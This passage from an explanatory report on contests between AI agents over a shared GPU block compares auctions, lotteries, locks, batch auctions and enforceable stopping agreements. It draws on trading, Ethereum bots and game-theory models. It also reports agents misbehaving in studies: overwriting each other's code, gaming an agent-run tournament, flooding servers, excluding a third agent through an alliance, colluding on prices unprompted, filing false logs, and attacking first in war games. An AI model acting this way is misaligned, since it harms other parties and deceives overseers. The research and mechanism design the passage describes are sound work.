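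Most of the language models that Shah and colleagues tested bid too little in such auctions. An agent that underbids can lose the block, but it cannot start an escalation that way. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, bid almost exactly what the item was worth to it. An ascending clock, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, brought every model for which there was enough data closer to the best strategy.

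The closing rule also affects when agents bid. In an eBay-style marketplace that Shah and colleagues simulated, models placed 63 per cent of decisive bids in the last scheduled period when the auction had a fixed end, and 7 per cent when a late bid extended it. An extension is safe there because losers pay nothing. In the GPU contest, an extension would remove the last round and recreate the dollar auction.

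A second-price auction also depends on an honest auctioneer. A cluster that runs the auction and receives a bid of 100 credits can add a fake bid of 99 and charge the winner 99 credits.

### Division in proportion to bids

The cluster could instead keep both payments and divide the block in proportion to them. If half the block is worth half as much as the whole, the companies pay the same amounts as in the Tullock contest. Two companies that both value the block at 100 credits still pay 25 each, but each is certain to get half the block instead of having an even chance of getting all of it.

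A company gains nothing by opening extra accounts, because its share depends only on its total payment. The rule wastes some value when the companies value the block differently. If A values the whole block at 100 credits and B values it at 50, A pays about 22 credits and B about 11. A gets two thirds of the block, and the two shares are worth about 83 credits in total, compared with 100 if A had it all. The rule fails for a job that needs the whole block, because a partial share is then worth nothing.

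The payments are essential. In the race for compute, the server also divided its computing power according to the agents' requests, but because requests were free, each agent got the most by asking for the maximum.

### A price that rises with demand

When a resource can serve several agents, its owner can raise the price until demand matches capacity. Suppose seven cars want two charging places. A place is worth 70 credits to the first car, 60 to the second, and so on down to 10. At any price between 50 and 60 credits, exactly two cars want to charge.

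The owner does not know these values, so it has to adjust the price by trial. A simple rule is

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + k(Dₜ − C),

where p is the price, D is the number of requests, C is the capacity and k is the size of the adjustment. If each extra credit on the price deters b requests, the gap between the current price and the right one is multiplied by 1 − kb in every round. The price therefore settles only if kb is between 0 and 2. With b = 4 and k = 0.1, the gap shrinks by 40 per cent a round. With k = 0.6, the price overshoots, and each swing is 40 per cent larger than the last.

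A price also can't separate agents that value the prize equally. If a place is worth 40 credits to all seven cars, they will all request it at a price of 39 and none will at 41. The owner then needs another way to choose among them, such as a lottery.

Charging for requests also helps against flooding. Under the lottery formula, two agents competing for a slot would each spend as much as before but send far fewer requests. The server would carry less load, and its operator would collect the fees.

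### A lottery or a rota

A free lottery enters each company once and picks the winner at random. Extra spending cannot improve a company's chances, so neither spends anything. If a block is worth 100 credits to each company, each gains 50 on average. A rota that gives the companies alternate nights achieves the same result.

Neither method takes account of who needs the block most tonight. Suppose, as in the example on caps, that the block is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20 credits to each company each night, independently of its worth to the other, and that both agents know both values. The nightly averages in credits are:

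| Rule | Value of the block to those who get it | Companies pay | Companies keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed contest in which both pay | 76 | 36 | 40 |
| Second-price auction | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Division in proportion to bids | 73 | 23 | 50 |
| Free lottery or rota | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The auction makes the best use of the block, but the companies keep more under the lottery. Which rule is better overall depends on what the agents spend to compete. If they pay the cluster money, it can spend that money on more GPUs, and the first column of figures measures the benefit to everyone. If they burn computing time or send floods of messages instead, nobody receives what they spend, and the last column measures the benefit to everyone.

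Companies can exploit a lottery, as they can a cap, by opening extra accounts. If accounts cost money and each one gets a ticket, the lottery becomes a Tullock contest. With a rota, the cluster must be able to identify which companies are entitled to a turn.

### A lock or an arbiter

With a lock, the first agent to ask gets exclusive use of the block until a set time, and the cluster ignores further requests. Without that time limit, an agent that crashes could hold the block forever. The cluster also has to reject work from an agent whose lock has expired, because that agent may not have detected the expiry.

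In Anthropic's codebase conflict, a lock could have stopped the agents from destroying each other's work while one of them was using the backend. But each agent could still have rewritten the backend in its own language when its turn came, so someone with authority over the service had to choose the language.

An arbiter can make such a choice, but the agents then have a reason to compete for its favour. The arbiter can limit this by fixing the test before it hears from them. When the agents organised their own tournament, one looked for measures that would suit its own language.

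### The race for speed in financial markets

A lock that goes to whoever asks first gives agents a reason to spend on speed. Trading firms have long had the same incentive because most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that this rule causes the race for speed.

Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell a share when public news raises the share's value. The firm tries to cancel its offer, while its rivals try to buy at the old price. If N firms are equally fast, one is trying to cancel and N − 1 are trying to buy, so a rival's order arrives first with probability (N − 1)/N, or 80 per cent with five firms. To cover these losses, firms widen the spread between the prices at which they buy and sell, and investors pay the wider spread.

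Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, gives the resulting equilibrium as

λ · s/2 = N · c,

where λ is the rate at which investors arrive, s is the spread and c is what each firm spends on speed. The left side is what investors pay through the spread, and the right side is the firms' total spending. Both equal the profit from trading at old prices, so dissipation is 100 per cent. In one round of the race, a company called Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster connections soon made it obsolete.

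Budish and his co-authors propose collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then settling them all at one price. With an interval of that length, a firm that is one millisecond faster than its rivals benefits only if news arrives in the last 1 per cent of the interval or so, when it can still react before the close and they cannot. When several firms want to buy at the old price, they have to outbid one another, so they compete on price instead of speed.

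*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured the race using exchange messages that include failed attempts to trade or cancel, which show the losers as well as the winners. The paper found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about 20 per cent of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

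The average race was worth about half of the smallest step by which a price can move, but together the races cost investors about 0.5 basis points of the value traded, or 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of immediate trades by 17 per cent, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is less certain than the London ones because it assumes other markets behave similarly.

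Exchanges have adopted a version of the idea. Cboe, an exchange operator, started short "periodic auctions" in Europe in 2015 and later in the United States, according to Markets Media's *Cboe Periodic Auctions Go Global*. Cboe's *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026) reports that periodic auctions handled 7.9 per cent of all European share trading, up from 5.2 per cent a year earlier, while continuous public order books handled 37.7 per cent. In the United States, volume in Cboe's periodic auctions roughly doubled in 2025, according to its *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review*. Cboe is the largest operator of these auctions in Europe, so it has an interest in presenting them as a success.

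Traders trigger these auctions, whereas in the original proposal the exchange's clock does. Markets Media reports that the European markets regulator, ESMA, asked for evidence on them after hearing concerns that traders might be using them to get round limits on trading volume. The auctions also run alongside continuous trading, where firms can still race. Their growth therefore shows that traders will use auctions, but it doesn't show that firms are spending less on the race.

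The GPU cluster could collect requests for a minute and treat them as simultaneous, so a lock would no longer go to the fastest agent. The cluster would not have to compete with a faster one.

### Bidding wars between bots on Ethereum

Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. In 2019, computers called miners added a block of transactions about every 15 seconds and usually put those with the highest fees first. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) studied bots that exploited price differences on exchanges running on the ledger. Every bot could see the same opportunity, but only the one whose transaction came first could take it, so they kept resubmitting their transactions with higher fees.

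In November 2018, a trader apparently made a typing error and offered to buy a token at ten times the market price. The mistake was worth 0.79 ether (Ethereum's currency), or about $267, to the first bot to take the offer. Two bots submitted a total of 85 bids in under 14 seconds. The winning bid came after about five seconds and offered 134 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of computing work, up from an opening bid of 25. The winner paid $5.13. The loser's transaction failed but still went into the block, and it cost about $1.50 at the same prices.

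The bots went on bidding for almost nine seconds after the winning bid. These later bids had no effect, but they show how high the bots would bid. The winner's last bid was 7,716 gwei, which would have meant a fee of about 0.87 ether for a prize of 0.79, a net loss of 0.08 ether. If a failed attempt had used as much computation as the actual loser's did, losing at that price would have cost about 0.26 ether, so winning would still have been the smaller loss, as in the dollar auction.

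Unlike in the dollar auction, though, a losing bot paid only part of its bid. The failed transaction used about 30 per cent as much computing work as the successful one. If a loser forfeits a fraction f of its fee b, winning at b is better than losing at about the same fee as long as V − b > −fb, or

b < V/(1 − f).

For a block worth 100 credits, the limit on rational bids is 100 if losers forfeit nothing and about 143 if they forfeit 30 per cent of their bids. There is no limit if they forfeit everything. The cluster could therefore cap rational bids by refunding even part of each losing bid.

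Most of the bots' opportunities did not lead to expensive bidding wars. Across 138,948 transactions, the winner kept a median of 65 per cent of the revenue after fees, although most opportunities had only one bidder. Even when bots competed, fees were usually small compared with the prize. Daian and colleagues suspect that the bots were cooperating without any agreement, keeping fees low at the miners' expense.

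In 2021, the research group Flashbots introduced a private channel through which bots could send miners sealed bids, and losing bids cost nothing. This ended the back-and-forth bidding, but the opportunities were still valuable. When several bots can see the same opportunity and the winner pays its own bid, each has to offer close to the full value to win, so most of the profit goes to whoever orders the transactions. After Ethereum replaced miners with validators in 2022, specialist firms called builders came to assemble most blocks and bid to have validators use them. Builders now compete for private access to valuable transactions and for the ability to bid at the last moment.

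### Letting agents move each other up the queue

A priority rule can also lead agents to form alliances. Huang and colleagues had three agents, A, B and C, share one GPU. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. GPU time cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour for the next 24. Each agent started with $180, enough for its first stage at the low price, and received $500 when it finished that stage. The agents queued in the order A, B, C. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front if it went to the back itself.

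In four of six trials, A moved C to the front after its own first stage. It never chose B, which was already next. In four trials, C moved A to the front in return. One agent described its move as "creating an ally". When this guarantee of priority was free, A and C tended to use all 20 cheap hours between them, and both finished their jobs while B did not. When it cost $80, the alliance ended once A had finished, because A would gain nothing more by paying to help C. Huang and colleagues report fewer cases of monopoly with the fee.

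But the fee did not help B. By the time A had finished, only four cheap hours were left. B's first stage needed six hours and would have cost $900 at the high price. C had finished only its first stage, so one agent completed its job instead of two. With no guarantees, the three first stages would have used 18 cheap hours. The second stages would then have cost $600 each, more than any agent had, so none would have finished.

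The 20 cheap hours were enough for exactly two jobs, so the alliance used them fully. But the alliance was unfair because A and C decided who would go without. A lottery for two ten-hour slots would also have allowed two jobs to finish, and would have given each agent a two-thirds chance of a slot.

Huang and colleagues conclude from their wider set of experiments that warnings in the prompt are often not enough. They did not test a warning in this queue, but in the closest test, the race for compute, telling agents to put the system first reduced the slowdown without ending it. A warning doesn't change the payoffs, so an agent told to be fair can still gain by acting unfairly.

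They recommend building the restraint into the rules instead, with audits, enforced fairness, safeguards against collusion and incentives for honest reporting. Anthropic similarly calls for redesigning systems for agents that can copy themselves, and describes this as an open problem. Neither sets out a complete market with rules for awarding a scarce resource.

Such a market could also halt bidding automatically when total fees reach, say, 100 credits. This would help with agents that react without calculating, like the two booksellers' pricing programs, because it would give a person time to correct their rules. It would do less to restrain agents that calculate, because they would face the same choice when bidding resumed, with the fees already paid still lost. For these agents, the halt has to end the contest, for example with a coin toss.

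### Collusion under the new rules

Agents can defeat an auction by agreeing not to compete. In the second-price auction, A could bid 100 and B zero. A would then get the block for free and pay B 50 credits. B has no reason to cheat, because if it outbid A, it would pay 100 credits for a block worth 100 and lose the side payment.

This agreement is harder to keep if the winner pays its own bid. A would want to bid only 1 credit, and B could then take the block for 2 and gain 98. But agents find it harder to bid well under that rule, because they have to guess how far below the block's value they can bid. Shah and colleagues estimate from published experiments that people's bids differed from the theoretical ones by an average of 24.8 per cent under that rule and 5.6 per cent in second-price auctions. Three of the large language models they tested also did worse under that rule.

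Agents can collude without being told to. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

Huang and colleagues found collusion less often. They had three agents set prices for ten rounds and exchange public messages, and counted a run as collusion if prices rose steadily or stayed high. They found collusion in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five when the agents were also advised to value long-term returns, and three of five when the agents had both that advice and a patient, reward-seeking personality. Five runs per setup are too few to show which instructions are safe.

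These agents were selling, but bidders can use the same methods to keep prices low. The cluster can limit its losses by setting a minimum price. If the minimum were 60 credits, the colluding companies would have to pay 60 for the block, but the block would go unused on any night when it was worth only 20 to each of them. Keeping the bids secret also makes it harder for the companies to check on each other, but then they cannot tell whether the cluster has invented a bid. An outside auditor could check the bids without publishing them.

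Companies may see collusion as a sensible way to avoid a costly fight. But the cluster loses revenue, and a company outside the agreement may lose its chance of the block if the others pool their money against it.

### Money and authority

A richer company does not automatically win a second-price auction. If both companies can afford 100 credits and the block is worth 100 to each, a company with 5,000 credits has no advantage. But if B has only 40 credits to spend, A gets the block every night for 40, even though B needs it just as much.

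The cluster's operator could correct this by giving each company the same number of credits each week and not letting companies buy or sell them. A company that bid heavily on Monday would have fewer credits left for Tuesday, so its bids would reflect which nights it needed most. As with a lottery, the operator would have to stop companies from opening extra accounts to collect more credits.

All these rules also need someone who can refuse access to an agent that ignores them. The cluster's owner can do this by rejecting jobs from any agent that has not won the block. In the codebase conflict, a lock would have worked only if the agents chose to respect it, because each had enough access to override it.

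The party with this authority may also abuse it. Ethereum's miners decided the order of transactions, so they could sell first place or take the opportunity themselves. Daian and colleagues argue that the sums at stake were large enough to tempt miners to rewrite recent parts of the ledger. The GPU cluster's operator has a milder conflict of interest. It keeps both agents' fees under the midnight rule, so it would earn less on any night when a new rule reduced their spending.

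## Stopping together

The parties to a contest can limit their spending by stopping, even if nobody changes the rules. In the GPU contest, an agent that stops first loses the block. But when both agents also face a shared loss, each may be willing to stop if the other does too.

Suppose the cluster gives the block to a randomly chosen request. Both agents send requests at the same rate, so each has a 50 per cent chance. An agent that sends more while the other does not raises its chance to 55 per cent. But if either of them sends more, there is a 12 per cent chance that the scheduler crashes and neither company gets the block. The expected gains in credits, with A's first, are:

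| | B holds steady | B sends more |
|---|---|---|
| A holds steady | 50, 50 | 39.6, 48.4 |
| A sends more | 48.4, 39.6 | 44, 44 |

If B holds steady, A does best to hold steady too. If B sends more, A should also send more, because it gets 44 credits that way and only 39.6 by holding steady. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both agents do best if they both hold steady, but A should risk it only if it thinks B is at least 73 per cent likely to do the same.

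### Two firms and a shared disaster

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this problem for two firms developing a dangerous technology. They start from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

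In the model, both firms advance at the same steady speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm continues, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good, so a firm that stops alone is still in danger. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster arrives, depends only on the more advanced technology. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard is zero and they keep earning from what they have built.

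Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops. A firm then compares the proportional gain in profit from going on with the hazard. If the gain after t years is 0.5/(1 + t) and the hazard is 0.05 a year, the two are equal when

0.5/(1 + t) = 0.05, so t = 9.

No equilibrium goes past year 9. By then, the hazard of continuing exceeds the gain, even in the best case for a firm, where its rival stands still. If one firm stops, the other sees it immediately and stops too. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race for both by stopping, and it prefers this to continuing. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms.

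They also show that the technology always advances at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never started. In this example, that point is also year 9, because the gain from continuing does not depend on the rival's technology. So both firms stop at exactly year 9.

Firms that can see each other's moves stop by year 9, but that is still later than they would choose together. Suppose a rival's progress cuts a firm's profit at the rate 0.25/(1 + t). If the firms could bind themselves to stop on the same date, they would count this loss too, and the net gain from continuing would fall to the level of the hazard in year 4. The chance of disaster by then is about 18 per cent, compared with 36 per cent by year 9.

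The ceiling rises when profit depends more on being ahead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms divide a market, and a parameter sets how strongly a technological lead increases a firm's share. The ceiling is about 1.0 units of technology when the parameter is 0, which means the firms always split the market evenly, and about 3.5 when the parameter is 1.

### When news of a stop arrives late

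The detection lag is the time between one party stopping and the other learning of it. During the lag, the firm that stopped loses profit to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh make the lag random and work through an example with constant rates. If the unit of time is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 25 per cent. The hazard is 1 a year, and firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year. From the start, the hazard exceeds the gain, so each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did.

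With an average lag of two years, the outcomes are worth the following to a firm, measured in years of its current profit:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10.00 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm stops when it finds out | 5.45 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it finds out | 3.24 |
| Both firms race forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never stops | 0.74 |

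Stopping first is worth more than racing forever here, but its value falls as the lag grows. If the rival notices at an average rate of ω times a year, stopping first is worth

0.74 + ω(10 − 0.74)/(ω + 1.35).

This equals 1.18, the value of racing forever, when ω is 1/15. If the average lag is longer than 15 years, a firm gains nothing by stopping first against a rival that races until it hears news. Endless racing is then an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. Stopping together is still an equilibrium too, so slow detection makes disaster possible but not inevitable. The critical lag is so long because, in this example, a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race.

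When detection is fast, each firm is tempted to let the other stop first. If the detection lag averages a hundredth of a year, or about four days, a firm gains about 0.075 years of profit by stopping second instead of first. But while both keep racing, each loses value at a rate of 7.5 years of profit a year, which cancels that gain in about four days. The firms are in a war of attrition over a very small prize, and neither has reason to hold out much longer than the lag.

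The race can therefore overshoot the ceiling, but the average overshoot is only of the same order as the lag. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for every equilibrium when detection is fast enough. They assume that a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit by at least some minimum share, however far the race has gone.

### Trust that the rival will stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival will ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm is rational with some probability p, meaning that it stops when stopping benefits it, and is otherwise a "crazy type" that never stops. A software agent may behave like the crazy type only because it lacks a working way to stop.

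The values in the table show how much trust a firm needs. Stopping first pays if

3.24p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 1.18,

which requires p to be at least 17.4 per cent. Stopping together on an agreed date is less demanding. The temptation there is to keep racing until news arrives that the rival really has stopped, so the firm should keep to the date if

10p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 5.45p + 1.18(1 − p).

This holds once p is at least 8.7 per cent. With less trust than that, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are rational. Between 8.7 and 17.4 per cent, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on which one the firms expect. Above 17.4 per cent, endless racing can't be certain, and the upper bound on its probability falls quickly as trust grows. If each firm thinks the other has a 50 per cent chance of being rational, the probability that two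 rational firms race forever is at most 4.4 per cent.

Faster detection can make stopping together harder. Cutting the average detection lag from two years to one raises the value of stopping first from 3.24 to 4.68, and the trust needed to stop first falls to 11.1 per cent. But waiting for confirmation also becomes less dangerous, so its value rises from 5.45 to 6.88, and the trust needed to stop together rises to 12.2 per cent.

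Fudenberg and Koh trace this effect for odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational (a probability of about 8.3 per cent). If the average lag is longer than about 28 months, the firms can sustain a joint stop, since waiting for proof would take too long. If it is between about 7 and 28 months, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. Below about 7 months, a firm gains by stopping first, and no equilibrium leads to certain disaster. An organiser that can improve monitoring only a little might therefore do better to build the firms' trust in each other first.

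### What carries over to software agents

The GPU contest has no shared disaster. If A stops, B takes the block at its current fee and the escalation ends, so B never has to decide whether to stop too. To stop together, the agents must agree on how to decide who gets the block. A free coin toss, for example, is worth 50 credits on average to each company. But an agent that breaks the agreement by paying 5 credits gets the block for certain and gains 95. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better information alone does not solve it.

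Some agents do share a loss. A flood of requests can crash a server that both need, and the agents fighting over Anthropic's codebase could have left the service unusable. But a shared loss gives agents a reason to stop only if stopping ends the damage. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let the danger continue after stopping, at the level the technology has reached. With a constant hazard of 0.05, the ceiling at year 9 then disappears because stopping no longer reduces the risk. Similarly, if two agents have planted harmful code in a shared system, the danger continues after they stop unless the code is removed.

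Stopping is also less final for software, which can restart in seconds. A therefore loses less by stopping first, since it can stop for a minute and resume if B does not follow. But B can resume just as easily, so A learns little from seeing B stop about what B will do over the next hour.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms pause and resume at any time. A level of safety rises steadily, more slowly than the firms can advance, and disaster threatens only while the leading firm is above it. Suppose safety rises at 40 per cent of the firms' top speed, and each firm's profit responds to technology as in the previous example. Racing then makes both firms' profits grow 15 percentage points a year faster than keeping pace with safety, because

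(1 − 0.4) · (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.15.

If going above the safety level brings a constant hazard of more than 0.15 a year, both firms are better off pacing than racing, but they may still race. If the firms respond only to the current state of the race, then in equilibrium they race when the hazard is low and pace when it is high. At levels in between, both equilibria are possible.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader goes a chosen distance past the safety level and then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. The equilibrium is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until release, because the longer they hide it, the bigger the lead they can build before a rival responds. An agent that prepares requests in secret and sends them all at the last minute could gain in the same way.

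Because A's company can replace an agent that stops, B needs to trust the company, and the agent's own good record is not enough.

Agents can learn of a stop within milliseconds if the cluster publishes it. The damage from a slower notice depends on how many actions agents can take during the lag. At thirty requests a second, a one-minute lag allows another 1,800 requests.

### Making a stop visible and believable

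A log is the easiest evidence that A has stopped. But if A keeps the log itself, B has to trust A's reporting, and the false reports in *AgentAbstain* give B reason to doubt it. The cluster's log of fees and requests is better evidence because A cannot edit it.

Even a reliable log shows only that A has been silent. If A normally sends thirty requests a second, one second of silence is evidence that it has stopped. But if A raises its fee at random moments, once an hour on average, there is about a 5 per cent chance that it will be silent for any given three hours without having stopped. It therefore takes longer to detect that an agent has stopped if it acts rarely, unless it announces this in a way that others can check.

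An agent can make its stop harder to reverse by giving up something it needs. If A returns its access key, and the cluster issues no new key to any of A's accounts before midnight, A can't resume until then. An agent can also release its lock on a shared file, but this shows only that others may now use the file, and the agent can still request the lock again.

A deposit that a company forfeits if it breaks the agreement gives it a reason to keep its word. A company that breaks the coin-toss agreement gains 45 credits, the difference between 95 and 50. The deposit should therefore exceed 45 credits if the cluster detects every breach, and 50 if it detects nine in ten. Whoever receives forfeited deposits has a reason to allege breaches, so someone who gains nothing from forfeiture should hold the deposits.

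A third party can also remove the problem of going first. Each agent sends it an order to stop, and once it has both orders, it stops both agents at the same moment. If B sends no order, A's has no effect and A loses nothing by sending it. In the example with the unstable scheduler, A no longer needs to be 73 per cent sure that B will hold steady, because A never holds steady alone. This works only if the third party can block both agents' requests. In the GPU contest, the third party would also have to keep both agents out until midnight, since each would gain by coming back.

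### Language models in a security dilemma

In a security dilemma, parties that would all prefer peace attack because each fears another will attack first. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a simple version. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing without seeing the others' choices, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes were attacking alone, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while another agent attacked. In a single period, attacking is better whatever the others do, so restraint makes sense only for the sake of later periods.

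Each game lasted at most ten periods. In the basic version, two agents played without knowing this limit and could not communicate. In the other versions, a third agent joined, the agents knew the exact length, or they could write public messages. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games of every version.

| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in period 1 | Wars with more than one attacker |
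|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 65% | 51 of 52 | 27 of 52 |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 59 of 65 | 51 of 65 |
| Known length | 100% | 60 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| Public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 7 of 34 |

Telling the agents how long the game would last had the clearest effect. An agent has no future to protect in period 10, the last one, so it should attack then. If both agents expect that, neither has a reason to hold back in period 9, and the same reasoning leads back to period 1. Several agents wrote out this argument before attacking. Sonnet never went to war in the basic version but did so in all 20 games when it knew the length. An agreement to stop therefore seems safer when the agents don't all know which period is last, although Chupilkin tested only one length.

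Adding a third agent raises the war rate partly because there is one more agent that can start a war on its own. If each model's readiness to attack had stayed the same, and its copies had chosen independently, the rate would have risen from 65 to about 71 per cent. The observed rate was 81.3 per cent, which suggests that the agents also became more ready to attack.

Allowing messages cut the war rate by 22.5 percentage points, but probably not because the agents persuaded each other. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was written, so none had read one before making its first choice. Yet war broke out in period 1 in 41 per cent of games with messages, compared with 64 per cent in the basic version. Only one war broke out after period 1 in each version, so reading the messages could have prevented very few wars. Knowing that they could communicate, or having to write a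 public message alongside their choice, may have made the agents more peaceful.

The effect also differed between models. Messages cut the war rate by 45 points for GPT-5 Mini and 40 for Gemini, but only 5 for GPT-5. Sonnet had no wars even without messages. In one game, a GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" one period ahead. Keeping this promise would have removed the detection lag, but nothing enforced it, and the payoffs favoured a surprise attack over an announced one.

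Chupilkin presents the study mainly as a method and does not claim that it predicts how states would behave. For software agents, one gap is that the instructions ranked the outcomes but did not specify how much each was worth or whether payoffs added up over the periods. An agent had good reason to attack at once if it took the game as a single prize, but to wait if it expected a payoff every period.

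### Agreements with a way out

Even binding commitments do not always help. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence and finds that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments. When the market is large enough, the firms in the model race even though success has a negative expected value.

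Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, study commitments that parties can escape. In their model, two players first decide whether to accept a joint commitment. It slightly lowers each player's payoff and takes effect only if both accept. The players then cooperate, defect or leave. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If either player leaves, both get the same exit payoff, between 0 and 1. Song and Han simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy more successful ones.

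Players are slightly more willing to accept the commitment if they can still leave afterwards. But once the commitment costs anything, cooperation falls to nearly zero, and more players leave as the exit payoff rises. Leaving gives a player a guaranteed payoff, while cooperating risks losing 1 to a defector.

Song and Han then add a reward for keeping the commitment. A strict rule gives it only to players who cooperate, while a flexible rule also gives it to players who leave. Suppose committing takes 0.1 off a player's payoff, and the exit payoff and the reward are both 0.5. Under the flexible rule, a player who commits and then leaves is sure of 0.9, whereas one who cooperates gets 1.4 against a cooperator and −0.6 against a defector. Under the strict rule, a player who leaves gets only 0.4.

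The strict rule produced more cooperation because it stopped players from signing up just to collect the reward and leave. But when the reward was small and players had a good alternative, the flexible rule could make the population better off by letting them leave to take it.

Widespread exit may be a good result for limiting escalation. Two agents that leave the contest for another cluster stop spending on it, even if neither has cooperated. However, in Song and Han's model the game ends for both players when one leaves, whereas in the GPU contest the agent that stays gets the block. The two companies should therefore agree on who gets the block if one of them leaves, and any reward should be paid only after the cluster has confirmed that the fees have stopped.

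### Who can enforce a stop

If one company runs both agents, it can switch them off. If two companies run them, the cluster's owner is the obvious enforcer, because it can refuse requests, hold deposits and carry out both stop orders at once. But it has no power outside its own cluster, and it collects fees from the agents' competition. The companies might pay it a fixed fee to enforce the agreement, or give the deposits to a payment firm that has no stake in the block.

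If one company supplies the model behind both agents, it could also suspend them. But the agents may run on models from different suppliers, and a supplier can see the agents' reasoning more easily than it can see who has paid what.

The companies could sign a contract and go to court if one breaks it. A court can award damages, but it can't act before midnight. The agreement may also be unlawful, since competition law in many countries forbids rivals from agreeing not to bid against each other. An agreement that the cluster's owner proposes and announces openly is easier to defend than one that the agents make privately.

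Without an outside enforcer, the companies can rely on the threat of future fights. Suppose they use the free coin toss each night, and any breach leads to a random war of attrition every night afterwards. A breach gains 45 credits tonight but loses an average of 50 on each later night, because neither company gains anything on average from the war of attrition. If δ is the chance after each night that they will compete again, keeping the agreement pays when

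50δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 45,

so δ must be at least 47 per cent. The threat is useless on a night that both know to be the last. It also requires each company to know who broke the agreement, which is hard if the breach comes from an account with no name attached. The cluster's owner can help even if it refuses to act as an enforcer, by publishing which company is behind each account and what it has paid.
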